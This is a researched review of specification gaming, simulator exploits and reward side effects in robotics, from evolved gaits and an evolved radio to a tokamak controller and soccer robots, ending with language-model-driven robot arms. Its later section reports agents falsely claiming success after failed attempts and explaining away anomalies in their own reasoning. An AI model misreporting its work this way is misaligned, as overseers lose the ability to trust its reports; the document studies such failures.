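$$m_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_i(t)$$

where $c_i(t)$ is 1 when the foot touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't.

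In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Batra, Fontaine and colleagues ran a search of this kind on a simulated humanoid. The score rewarded forward progress and stability and subtracted points for energy use. One fast gait they found was a jump, with the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

The standard task also ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra's team told Dharna and colleagues that they removed this limit to see what, if anything, the search would find. The humanoid fell over immediately and propelled itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground, which the team had thought impossible.

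The height limit was there to help training. Dharna and colleagues explain that a humanoid that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor loses reward for the wasted energy, and the learning algorithm counts that loss against the good steps too. Ending the attempt when the humanoid falls avoids this. But the limit was also the only thing in the task that strictly required the humanoid to stay upright, so removing it changed what counted as a solution.

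*Robots that can adapt like animals*, by Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), describes the six-legged robot. They wanted a damaged robot to find a new way of walking within two minutes, so they collected gaits in advance in a simulator. They scored each gait by how far the robot moved in a given direction in 5 seconds. The program rounded the share of time each of the six feet touched the ground to one of five values, which gives $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. A finished collection held about 13,000 gaits.

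The team expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. No rule required the robot to stay upright. The program also ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact during the flip didn't count.

Leaving the start of a trial out of the score is normally a sensible precaution. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in 1994 and scored their average speed over ten seconds, they evolved to be tall and fall over. Sims fixed this by letting them settle before scoring began. A similar unscored period gave the hexapod time to turn over.

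### Gaming, or a valid answer

Dharna and colleagues describe the hip slide as similar to the elbow walk, but they classify it under exploited environments, whereas Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walk under unexpected but valid solutions.

"Valid" seems the better label for the humanoid, because Batra's team had asked an open question about what would turn up, and the slide is an answer to it. The same policy, with the same motion and score, would have been specification gaming in a project to build a walking humanoid.

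The hexapod is harder to classify. Its score was accurate, because the simulated robot did cover the distance, but the label on its cell was misleading. Cully and colleagues use ground contact to measure how much each leg is involved in a gait, and an elbow walker relies heavily on its legs while its contact shares are all zero. The search had found a flaw in the proxy that sorted the gaits, not in the one that scored them. A robot that had lost a leg might then try the elbow walk because it is labelled as using no legs. That mistake would waste little time, since the recovery method tests each gait on the robot, at about 8 seconds a trial, and lowers its estimate if the gait does badly.

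### How a simulator's errors become useful

Sliding and elbow walking involve no obviously impossible forces. Other simulated walkers depend on them. If $J(\pi)$ is the reward that a policy would earn on a real robot and $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the simulator's error for that policy, training sees only the sum:

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\varepsilon(\pi)$$

Choosing the policy with the highest $\hat J$ favours policies with large positive errors. Suppose 1,000 policies would each score 10 on the real robot, and the simulator's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The best of them will appear to score about 13. A learning algorithm can find larger errors than this random sample contains, because it can adjust the policy step by step towards where the error is largest.

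Some of these errors come from the way a simulator handles time. Sims's simulator first used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short step. For a limb that swings back and forth like a mass on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a limb that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over that second. At ten swings a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold. These numbers are only an illustration, but Lehman and colleagues report the corresponding behaviour: some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

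Simulated robots can also gain energy from errors in how the simulator handles contact with the ground. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, a case Lehman and colleagues also describe. Evolution produced bodies with very few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots drift quickly across the floor. The researchers added damping, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

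Current simulators still have faults of this kind. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined a task in which a robot puts a can in a basket. The physics engine sometimes reported that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about 21.5 mm when the two weren't touching, and it removed the whole overlap in one step of 4 milliseconds. That takes a speed of

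$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}}\approx 5.4\ \text{m/s}$$

which is enough to throw the can out. In one episode it left at 22 metres per second.

This error mostly lowered the robot's score. On five container tasks, such a launch occurred in 40 of one policy's 44 failures, but also in 19 of its successes, and a can that flew out sometimes landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues were testing finished policies, so no policy was learning to use the launches, though one trained in the same simulator might. With a smaller threshold in the collision software, the launches disappeared and the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89.

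An exploit can also be the most dangerous behaviour available. In 1997 Feldt evolved controllers to brake simulated aircraft landing on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues report that some controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the program treated the landing as a perfectly gentle stop.

### When the simulator is learned

Some simulators are neural networks. A **world model** learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action, and researchers can then train a policy on its predictions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way to dodge fireballs in the computer game *Doom*. In some attempts, the agent exploited a weakness in the model that the real game doesn't have. It moved so that the predicted monsters never fired, and when a fireball began to form, it moved so that the fireball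 vanished.

The model had a setting for how random its predictions were. At a very low setting, the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent didn't need a trick. Policies trained there usually earned the top score of 2,100 in the model but did worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but too much prevented the agent from learning.

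World models tend to be wrong about situations missing from their training data. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a world model of a legged robot that was trained only on data from one fully trained policy. The model predicted steady walking for another policy, but the robot collapsed immediately when that policy was run in a detailed physics simulator. Training on data from a wider range of policies reduced the problem.

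Accurate predictions on average are weak protection against a learned simulator producing policies that fail outside it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested policies for the four-legged ANYmal D robot trained in different learned simulators. Every simulator the researchers trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in a separate physics model. Across 19 simulators, those with lower short-term prediction error tended to produce worse walking, although the planned statistical tests were inconclusive.

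### What happened on real robots

The simulated Open Ant's jittering gait could not work on a real floor, and similar mismatches between simulation and hardware have made other robots fall. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes most of this gap to motor behaviour and communication delays, and also cites inaccurately simulated ground contact.

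*Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a policy that learned a backflip for the four-legged Unitree Go1 in a simplified simulation. The simulation left out the way a body becomes harder to rotate when its legs extend. When the physical robot tried the flip, it didn't build up enough spin and landed on its back. After further training that accounted for the full body, it completed the flip in 9 of 10 trials. Training probably hadn't steered the original policy toward the simulation's error, but the policy succeeded there only because of it.

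A failure on hardware doesn't always provide the data needed to fix it. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), researchers tried to correct a simulator using recordings from Digit, a two-legged robot. Digit fell when it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking. The researchers could not make the simulator reproduce the fall, and policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way.

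Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, deliberately ran exploits on a real robot. They trained policies to find errors in a world model or its learned reward, ran those policies on the robot, and recorded what happened. They added the recordings to the training data, so the model no longer made the same mistakes. They repeated this seven times on a Unitree G1 humanoid, collecting 4.4 of the model's 20.9 hours of data. A policy trained entirely in the corrected model then grasped a real box by its handle and lifted it.

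The set-up limited what a bad policy could do. The finished policy could change each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step, with ten steps a second, or about 11 degrees per second, and a separate controller handled the body's movement. A policy that exploits a model of fast walking would be riskier to try.

Practice in an uncorrected world model may still help a robot. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared three policies on real robot arms, with 200 trials each. The starting policy succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 39% after training in an uncorrected model and 51% after training in a model better aligned with real physics. Both models had learned from the same robot recordings. At this sample size, the 8-point gain could be due to chance, but the 20-point gain almost certainly isn't.

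In these trials the robots fell or failed at their tasks. Clear reports of robots broken by simulator exploits are hard to find, perhaps because researchers usually notice the strange motion in simulation and fix it there.

### The circuit that became a radio

The best-documented exploit of real physics comes from an experiment with electronic circuits, not robots. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell evolved circuits on a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm on a computer set how the switches connected ten transistors, and the board ran each design as a real circuit. Bird and Layzell thought such methods might one day help engineers design robot sensors.

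The task was to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how quickly the charge drains away. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so in early runs that rewarded only oscillation, evolution had no better circuits to select. Layzell then added a reward for any output, even noise.

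The resulting score has three ingredients, namely the strength of the output, its closeness to 25 kHz and its steadiness:

$$\text{score}=a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}}-|f_{\text{target}}-f|\bigr)\quad\text{if } f>60\ \text{Hz}$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output and $f$ is its average frequency. The lowest and highest frequencies measured are $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The constant $k$ sets the second term's maximum value at 3. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit scored only $a$, because Layzell wanted to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

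The equipment took 20 measurements at intervals of 100 microseconds, so it observed each circuit for 2 milliseconds. That is 50 cycles at 25 kHz, but a very short time in which to judge whether a signal is stable. Some invented readings show the effect, with $a$ in volts:

| Signal | Strength | Average frequency | Steadiness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True oscillator | 0.10 | 25 kHz | 1.00 | 3.10 |
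| Stray radio signal over 2 ms | 0.05 | 24 kHz | 0.95 | 2.79 |
| The same signal over a longer time | 0.05 | 20 kHz | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mains hum | 0.05 | 50 Hz | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that some other high-scoring circuits had a weak output of 10 to 50 thousandths of a volt, with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and the signals stayed steady just long enough for the circuits to score well.

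A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near.

This is a clear case of specification gaming, because the circuit scored high without generating a steady signal of its own. The circuit did no harm, but it would have been useless away from those computers. The reward for noise was a form of reward shaping that selected for amplifiers. Layzell had foreseen one stray signal, the mains hum, and filtered it out, but the radio signals passed the filter because their frequency was higher.

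### What a hardware test removes and adds

Exploits that depend on false physics don't work on hardware. A real floor doesn't add energy to a foot that presses into it, and a real can doesn't jump away from a wall it isn't touching. But a flawed score can still lead a real robot to do the wrong thing. The simulated arm learned to open the wrong drawer, and the same behavior carried over to a physical robot because pulling a drawer doesn't depend on false physics.

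Anything in the room can affect a physical circuit, while a simulator contains only the influences its programmer chose to include. Hardly anyone would include radio waves from the computer on the next desk. Bird and Layzell report other hidden dependencies. Some circuits used the oscilloscope as part of their wiring and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by 30%. These circuits produced the right output under test, so they show overfitting to one laboratory more than gaming, but no one could tell the two apart from a score measured in that laboratory.

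Real sensors add loopholes too. The physical hexapod estimated its movement with a camera mounted on top. When damage made the robot flip over, the software sometimes reported that it had moved several metres. Cully and colleagues therefore counted any reading below zero or above 2 metres as zero. The undamaged robot's gaits rarely exceeded 1.8 metres in 5 seconds, so the cut-off would discard few valid readings. Without that rule, a search that rewarded distance might have selected gaits that made the robot fall over.

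Speed may explain why the clearest hardware exploit comes from a circuit and not a walker. The board could set up, settle and measure a design in about 8 milliseconds, or roughly 450,000 designs an hour. The hexapod needed 8 seconds per gait, or 450 an hour. Its collection of gaits required 40 million attempts, which would have taken the physical robot about ten years of continuous running. Cully and colleagues avoided even a smaller comparison on hardware because it would have repeatedly worn out or broken the robot. Slow trials give a search fewer chances to find a loophole, but this accidental protection will weaken as robots learn for longer on hardware or in fleets.

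## The fusion controller that strained its machine

Two controllers that DeepMind trained in simulation put real machines at risk, unlike the circuit that became a radio. One held a plasma steady inside a fusion experiment in Switzerland but strained the equipment around it. The other controlled small humanoid robots playing soccer, and early versions broke the gears in the robots' knees.

### What the coils do

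A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel used in nuclear fusion research. It contains a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Magnetic fields push on charged particles, so coils around the vessel can keep the plasma away from the wall. Martin Riedmiller, who leads a research team at DeepMind, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast TalkRL that without active control the plasma would touch the vessel, lose its energy and damage the wall.

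This case took place on TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss university EPFL. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) outlines what its coils do. Some work like one side of a transformer, inducing the voltage that keeps a current flowing through the plasma. Vertical magnetic fields move the plasma towards or away from the centre of the ring, and radial fields move it up or down. The coils also shape the plasma.

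A tall plasma holds its heat better than a squat one, but it tends to shoot up or down. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) stabilised one plasma whose vertical instability had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz. At that rate, a small displacement roughly quadruples every millisecond.

Engineers usually handle this with a separate controller for each quantity and decide in advance which coils serve which purpose. DeepMind and EPFL replaced these controllers with a single neural network. It read about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of all 19 control coils, 10,000 times a second.

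### What earned reward

For each experiment, the researchers chose targets such as a plasma current, a position and a set of points on the desired outline. A program turned the error on each target into a quality score $q_i$ between 0 and 1, then combined the scores into one reward. One of its methods was a weighted geometric mean:

$$r=\left(q_1^{w_1}\,q_2^{w_2}\cdots q_n^{w_n}\right)^{1/(w_1+\dots+w_n)}$$

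The weights $w_i$ set the importance of each target. A single bad score lowers the reward sharply. With equal weights, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. But a quantity that isn't among the targets has no effect on the reward. If the third score measured mechanical strain and the designers left it out, the reward would be 0.9.

If the controller crossed certain limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, it also received a large negative reward and the attempt ended.

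The researchers trained the network entirely in simulation. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and the vessel, and the balance of forces inside the plasma. About 5,000 copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. The researchers then ran the network on TCV without further training. In one published demonstration, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in a plasma current of up to 150 kiloamperes, and 0.75 cm in the plasma's outline.

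Degrave and colleagues argue that "a well-designed reward function will be minimally specified", because this leaves the algorithm free to find its own way to the goal. That freedom sometimes helped. When they specified only a certain position and current, the controller produced a squat plasma that didn't have the vertical instability.

### Coils meant for another purpose

Riedmiller told TalkRL that the first controller to work on the real machine kept the plasma stable for about two seconds, which the EPFL physicists had not thought possible. It did this by using coils that "were not meant to keep the plasma", which put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. A human engineer would have known to avoid this, but nobody had built that knowledge into the controller. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they were afraid it would eventually break the machine.

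Riedmiller reports strain and a fear of breakage, but no breakage.

He doesn't explain how the strain arose, but basic physics suggests one way it could have. Two coils pull together or push apart with a force proportional to the product of their currents, so limiting each current separately may not protect the structure that holds the coils. Suppose each current can range from −1 to 1, and the supports can withstand a pull of 1 but a push of only 0.3. Currents of 0.8 and −0.8 are within both limits but produce a push of 0.64, more than twice what the supports can take. Engineers who never run the two coils with opposing currents have little reason to specify a limit on the push.

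The simulator computed every coil's current, so the unusual pattern was probably visible before the controller ran on TCV. Because the reward tracked only the plasma, nobody had a reason to look for the pattern.

Accounts of the repair differ slightly. Dharna and colleagues report that the team removed the coils from the controller's action space and retrained it. Riedmiller describes the new constraint as "do not use the coils in that way", after which the controller found a different policy. His wording could also mean that the team restricted how the controller used the coils, which would fit better with the published controllers, since they command all 19. However, the team may have removed some coils temporarily. Dharna and colleagues also credit Riedmiller with saying that reinforcement learning exploits everything it can to get reward. The podcast's host, Robin Chauhan, said this,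 and Riedmiller agreed.

The evidence for this physical case is a spoken recollection by a senior member of the team. Degrave and colleagues do not mention the strain in their paper. They report that their controllers used the ohmic and poloidal field coils together to drive the plasma current, whereas conventional designs keep the two groups strictly separate. Nothing connects this to the episode that worried the physicists, although it sounds similar.

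The team did account for one hardware limit. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction, so in some experiments the researchers penalized currents near zero, and the controller learned to push through zero with a higher voltage. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a similar penalty on another machine, whose power module lets each coil's current cross zero only once. The controller loses reward for each of 17 coils whose current crosses more than once. The penalty is based on currents predicted by a learned model, so it could miss a forbidden crossing if the prediction is wrong.

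A stricter approach makes the forbidden command impossible. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), the policy can request a plasma current only between 10 and 16 million amperes, and can change the request by at most 0.05 million amperes every half second. Crossing the whole range therefore takes at least a minute, even if a faster change would earn more reward. Either method would have worked for the coils on TCV, but both require someone to think of the limit first.

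### Soccer robots that broke their knees

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran et al., 2023) gives the clearest report of actual breakage. The researchers trained a policy in simulation to play one-against-one soccer, then ran it on Robotis OP3 humanoids, which are 51 cm tall and weigh 3.5 kg. The finished policy walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the robot's scripted walk.

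Along the way, the researchers found that highly dynamic gaits and kicks often overstressed the knees. The feet hit the ground or the ball hard enough to break gears. They responded by adding a penalty for high torque, or twisting force, at the knees. The total reward was a weighted sum, and the penalty can be written as

$$r_{\text{knee}}=-0.01\sum_{\text{knees}}|\tau|\,[\,|\tau|>5\ \text{Nm}\,]$$

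where $\tau$ is the torque at a knee and the bracket is 1 when the torque exceeds 5 newton-metres and 0 otherwise. This is one reading of the description. Haarnoja and colleagues write in the main text that they penalised torque peaks above 5 Nm, while their table of rewards mentions only the size of the torque. They also leave open whether the whole peak counts or only the part above the threshold.

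The threshold makes sense because the simulated motors could exert at most 4.1 Nm. Under this reading, the penalty applies only to impacts, not to ordinary effort.

The penalty has a weight of 0.01, while scoring a goal has a weight of 1,000. A jolt of 15 Nm lasting one control step, a fortieth of a second, reduces the reward by 0.15. The discount factor is 0.99, so if a goal is five seconds away, scoring one step sooner is worth about 1.35. By this estimate, the robot would still gain by accepting eight such jolts to score one step sooner. The penalty is small relative to the gain, like the 0.2 per cut that failed to stop the shelving robot.

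The penalty seems to have been enough anyway. With it and a reward for staying upright, the policies "rarely broke knee gears" and still played well. This is probably because many of the hard impacts gained the robot almost nothing, so even a small penalty made gentler movement the better choice. Haarnoja and colleagues don't report how many gears broke before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

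The policy also tended to lean forward as it walked, which made it faster in simulation but often made the real robot fall on its face. To counter this, the reward for staying upright now gave the full bonus only if the robot tilted by no more than about 11.5 degrees.

A simulated experiment in the same study comes closer to specification gaming. When the researchers rewarded the robot only for scoring and penalised it only for conceding, without first teaching it to stand up, it rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. When they added their usual shaping rewards and a penalty for being on the ground, the robot got up and stood still. They solved the problem by training it to get up and to score separately, then combining the two skills.

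### Side effect or specification gaming

One way to classify these cases is to imagine that the damaged object cannot be damaged, and ask whether the score would change.

| Object | What happened | Score if the object were indestructible |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in a robot's path (hypothetical) | Knocked over | Unchanged |
| Tokamak (physical) | Strained | Unchanged |
| Knee gears (physical) | Broken | Unchanged |
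| Book for three locations (hypothetical) | Cut into three | Falls from 3 to 1 |

This is roughly what happened in training for the tokamak and the knees. Neither reward initially included mechanical stress, and simulated gears don't break, so the policies earned their scores in simulation without causing any damage. By this test, the strain and the broken gears are side effects, while cutting the book is specification gaming.

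It seems more useful to call the tokamak case a side effect than specification gaming. One could argue that it is gaming too, because the physicists wanted a stable plasma in a machine they could use again the following week, and a strategy that threatens the machine doesn't fully deliver that. But nobody wants a broken vase either, so by this reasoning every side effect would be specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues also leave the case out of their chapter on reward hacking and place it among cases of AI in science. Riedmiller says the strategy gave the physicists a new insight.

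The vase only stands in the robot's path, but the tokamak controller held the plasma with the same coils that caused the strain. The soccer robot's hard steps and kicks were likewise part of how it played. Protecting equipment needed for the task can mean giving up some performance. Riedmiller doesn't say whether the second controller held the plasma as well as the first.

This is also why the tokamak is the closest documented case to the divided book. The Lego toy that came apart in a robot's gripper looks more like the book, but it broke by accident, whereas on TCV, optimizing for reward produced the harmful strategy. The controller reached its goal without accounting for a limit so obvious to the engineers that nobody had written it down. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine's mechanical safety margin was an attribute missing from the proxy, so the controller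 could use it up.

The tokamak's reward measured the plasma correctly, so adding the missing constraint was enough to fix the task, but the shelving robot's programmer would also have to change what the objective counts.

### Damage that comes after the score

A part that wears out over hundreds of attempts never lowers the reward in any of them, because training ends each attempt after a fixed time and starts the next with the machine as good as new. That time was one second for most of the tokamak experiments and 50 seconds for soccer. Rewarding good performance therefore doesn't teach a controller to prevent this wear, even though a broken coil would have ruined later experiments and a robot with a broken knee can't score.

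Discounting shortens the view further. The tokamak controller used a discount factor of 0.99 with 10,000 steps a second, so an event a tenth of a second away counts for

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

of its full value. Even if the simulator had included a coil that broke half a second later, the loss would have had almost no influence on the action that caused it. A designer who wants to prevent slow damage therefore has to charge for the stress at the moment it occurs, as the knee penalty does.

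That makes the stress a proxy for wear, covering only the parts someone chose to measure. Haarnoja and colleagues penalised torque at the knees but not at the hips. They altered the hip joints to spread the load, fitted bumpers to the torso, and installed new forearms that wouldn't snag on the robot's cables. The robots still needed regular maintenance because their performance degraded quickly, mainly through loose hip joints and miscalibrated position sensors.

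## Robots directed by language models

Nobody had written down the limit that DeepMind's controller broke on TCV, because every engineer there knew it. A large language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, including much about how people treat books. Suppose a librarian tells a robot run by such a model to shelve the dye-making book under chemistry, history or new arrivals. The model can almost certainly infer that the librarian wants the book in one piece. Whether the robot acts on that inference may depend on how its program is chosen and who checks the result.

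### From an instruction to a movement

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for a language model to direct a robot. The model can break the instruction into short commands, such as "pick up the book", and pass them to a second model trained on robot movements. It can write a program that controls the robot by calling ready-made functions for finding and grasping objects. Or it can look at the camera images itself and command each movement of the gripper.

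In a simulator, a short program can check whether a robot has finished its task by reading the true positions of the objects. On hardware, a person often does the checking. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes trials in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra controlled eight real robot set-ups, from single arms to a humanoid. A person judged each trial by its physical outcome and ignored the model's own report, while an operator held an emergency stop. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug.

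These robots seldom fail because they misunderstand the task. RoboARCade has 22 simulated tasks, each made up of subtasks. Misreading what to do in the scene caused the final failure in only 2 to 6% of the subtasks that the models attempted. The best model, Astra, completed only about half of all subtasks. Most failures came from choosing a poor method or carrying out a good one imprecisely.

### A book knocked flat

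In *ASPIRE*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the program-writing approach. A coding agent (a language model that can write and run software) writes a program for a robot arm. The system records each function call the program makes, with images from before and after the call. The agent reads this record, works out what went wrong, edits the program and runs it again. If the result is still poor, an evolutionary search generates several programs per round and keeps the one that succeeds most often. The final program is then tested on 50 layouts that the agent has not practised on.

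*Encore* (2026), which describes a rival system, points out that people wrote some of the rules for reading ASPIRE's records, including the gripper width that counts as a grasp. That width is a proxy for holding the right object, and a gripper closed on the wrong object of a similar size would also satisfy the rule.

In one simulated task, the arm has to put a book under a shelf. The gap is too low for a hand holding the book upright. A person operating the arm by remote control held the book by its top edge, tilted it and slid it in. None of the four models found that method:

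| Model | Method in the episode shown | Success over 50 layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Carried the book above the cabinet and stalled | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Rolled the book flat but put it in the compartment above the right one | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rolled the book flat, dropped it and pushed it under | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under | 68% |

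The Claude models come from the company Anthropic. After an evolutionary search, Opus 5.5 reached 100% and Astra 96%.

A program can knock over a book without a special function, simply by moving the hand into it. The Lego robot similarly reversed by combining two turns. Lu and colleagues note that ASPIRE's fixed set of functions limits what a program can do, but those functions evidently still allow rough handling.

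The second task was to push a plate to the front of a stove, with a bowl and a box blocking the route. Opus 4.6 made pushing motions that didn't move the plate, and Opus 5 lost its grip and dragged the bowl instead. Both scored 0%. Opus 5.5 pushed both obstacles aside before pushing the plate, and succeeded in 84% of layouts. Astra lifted the plate over them and set it down in front of the stove, and succeeded in 62%.

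Each description of a method comes from a single episode chosen to illustrate a strategy, while the percentages cover all 50 layouts, so the two can differ a lot. In a third task, putting a mug in a microwave, the episode shown for Opus 4.6 ends with the mug on top of the microwave, yet its program succeeded in 54% of layouts. The percentages also vary between sets of runs. Opus 5 scored 0% on the plate task here, but 14% and 88% in two other sets that Lu and colleagues report. In the set that scored 88%, it could use notes from earlier tasks.

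### When an unexpected method is a good one

Most people would accept a robot knocking a paperback flat and pushing it under a shelf, especially if a hand can't fit in the gap, but they would object if the book were a rare manuscript with a weak binding. The simulated motion and the score could be the same in both cases, because the simulated book is presumably a rigid block that can't be damaged.

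A damaged binding would count as a side effect under the test used for the tokamak and the broken gears, because the robot gains nothing by damaging the book.

In the plate task, Opus 5.5 pushed the plate as instructed but moved two other objects to do it. Astra left those objects alone but ignored the word "push". If the aim was to have the plate in front of the stove, Astra's method seems more considerate, particularly if the bowl is full of soup. If the plate were too heavy for the arm to lift safely, "push" would be the most important word in the instruction. Someone who knows why the request was made can usually tell which case applies, but the plate's final position doesn't show which.

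ASPIRE's search doesn't settle it either, because it ranks programs by how often they succeed. If a gentle program put the book under the shelf in 60% of practice layouts and a rough one did so in 68%, the search would keep the rough one. A language model may prefer gentle methods when it writes programs, but it would have to avoid rough ones consistently. Suppose 2% of its programs use a method that the owner would dislike and that scores better than the rest. The chance that at least one such program turns up among $N$ independent tries is

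$$1-(1-0.02)^N$$

which is about 18% for 10 programs and 64% for 50. These numbers are invented, and programs that build on one another are not independent. Still, a search can find and keep a method that the model rarely proposes.

### Hidden traps and false reports of success

A robot that notices when something has gone wrong can correct it before anyone complains. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 simulated tasks, each containing at least one hidden trap, such as a key that turns in only one direction, an empty carton that looks identical to the other boxes but collapses under a load, or a nearly invisible lid on a box that looks open. For every version of a task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted robot could succeed if it knew about the trap and would fail if it didn't.

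Six models controlled the arm directly, with three versions of each task and up to three attempts at each version. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Succeeded on the first attempt | Succeeded within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |

The leading models often corrected their own mistakes. Astra made and corrected a mistake in 52 of its 60 first-attempt successes, and Opus 5.5 did so in 39 of 57.

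The models were much worse at working out why an attempt had failed. A thin card weighted at one end tipped off its shelf if the robot slid that end out first. In 10 of 11 retries, Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the same end out first again. In another experiment, the researchers gave new agents the records of failed attempts. Opus 5.5 succeeded 43% of the time when told only that the attempt had failed, and 93% of the time when also told the hidden cause. Astra's rate rose from 29% to 71%. The models could usually carry out a repair once they knew what was wrong.

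Some agents also falsely reported success. Xie and colleagues examined two visually subtle tasks, one involving the invisible lid and the other a phone whose clear end caps make it longer than it looks. Agents reported success in 85% of their failed attempts at these tasks. In 69% of the false reports by Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent noted something odd in its written reasoning and then explained it away.

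In one attempt by Opus 5.5, the gripper repeatedly stopped too high as it lowered a blue cube. The agent decided that the cube had reached the bottom of the box and let go. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", although both blue cubes were lying on the lid. Asking Opus 5.5 to verify every condition before finishing raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%. As with the hovering claw, looking again at a similar image doesn't help much when a cube is on a clear lid, so the agent had to probe the opening with its gripper.

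False reports were common in other simulated tests too. In RoboARCade, Astra wrongly reported success or moved on too early in 24% of the subtasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 39%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a task in which the robot had to hang mugs on pegs. In the camera image, a mug's handle overlapped a peg, and Astra took this as proof that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table.

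These false reports are mistakes, not specification gaming. The evaluator read the true state of the simulator, so a false report earned nothing. Such a report could earn a reward if a trainer relied on it, or on a judge that saw only the robot's camera images. This matters more on hardware, where nobody can read the true state. When ASPIRE's researchers had Astra solve a Rubik's Cube with two real arms, the software confirmed only that the arms had moved as commanded, and Astra had to judge whether each step had worked.

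### Wishes that people leave unstated

In 13 tasks, LEAF also tracked whether agents kept each completed step intact, such as a block placed on its mark. Opus 5.5 undid an earlier step in 36% of its attempts, and Astra and Sonnet 5.5 did so in about half of theirs. The agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of those attempts. They usually carried on with the next object without going back.

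Astra showed the same weakness in a household simulation, where it left a refrigerator open and moved on to the next step. Any current language model can explain why someone would want the refrigerator closed. The agent left it open because it lost track of a change it had made, and knowing more about people's habits would not necessarily prevent that.

Tests of whether robots respect unstated wishes are harder to find. LEAF's instructions state many of the wishes a robot should respect. One adds that "Everything else must stay on the tray", and another requires a tall glass bottle to remain standing exactly where it is. This makes the scoring fair, but a robot that leaves the bottle alone may only be following the instruction. Embodied Playground has the opposite limitation, because its bookshelf rules leave out the condition of the books.

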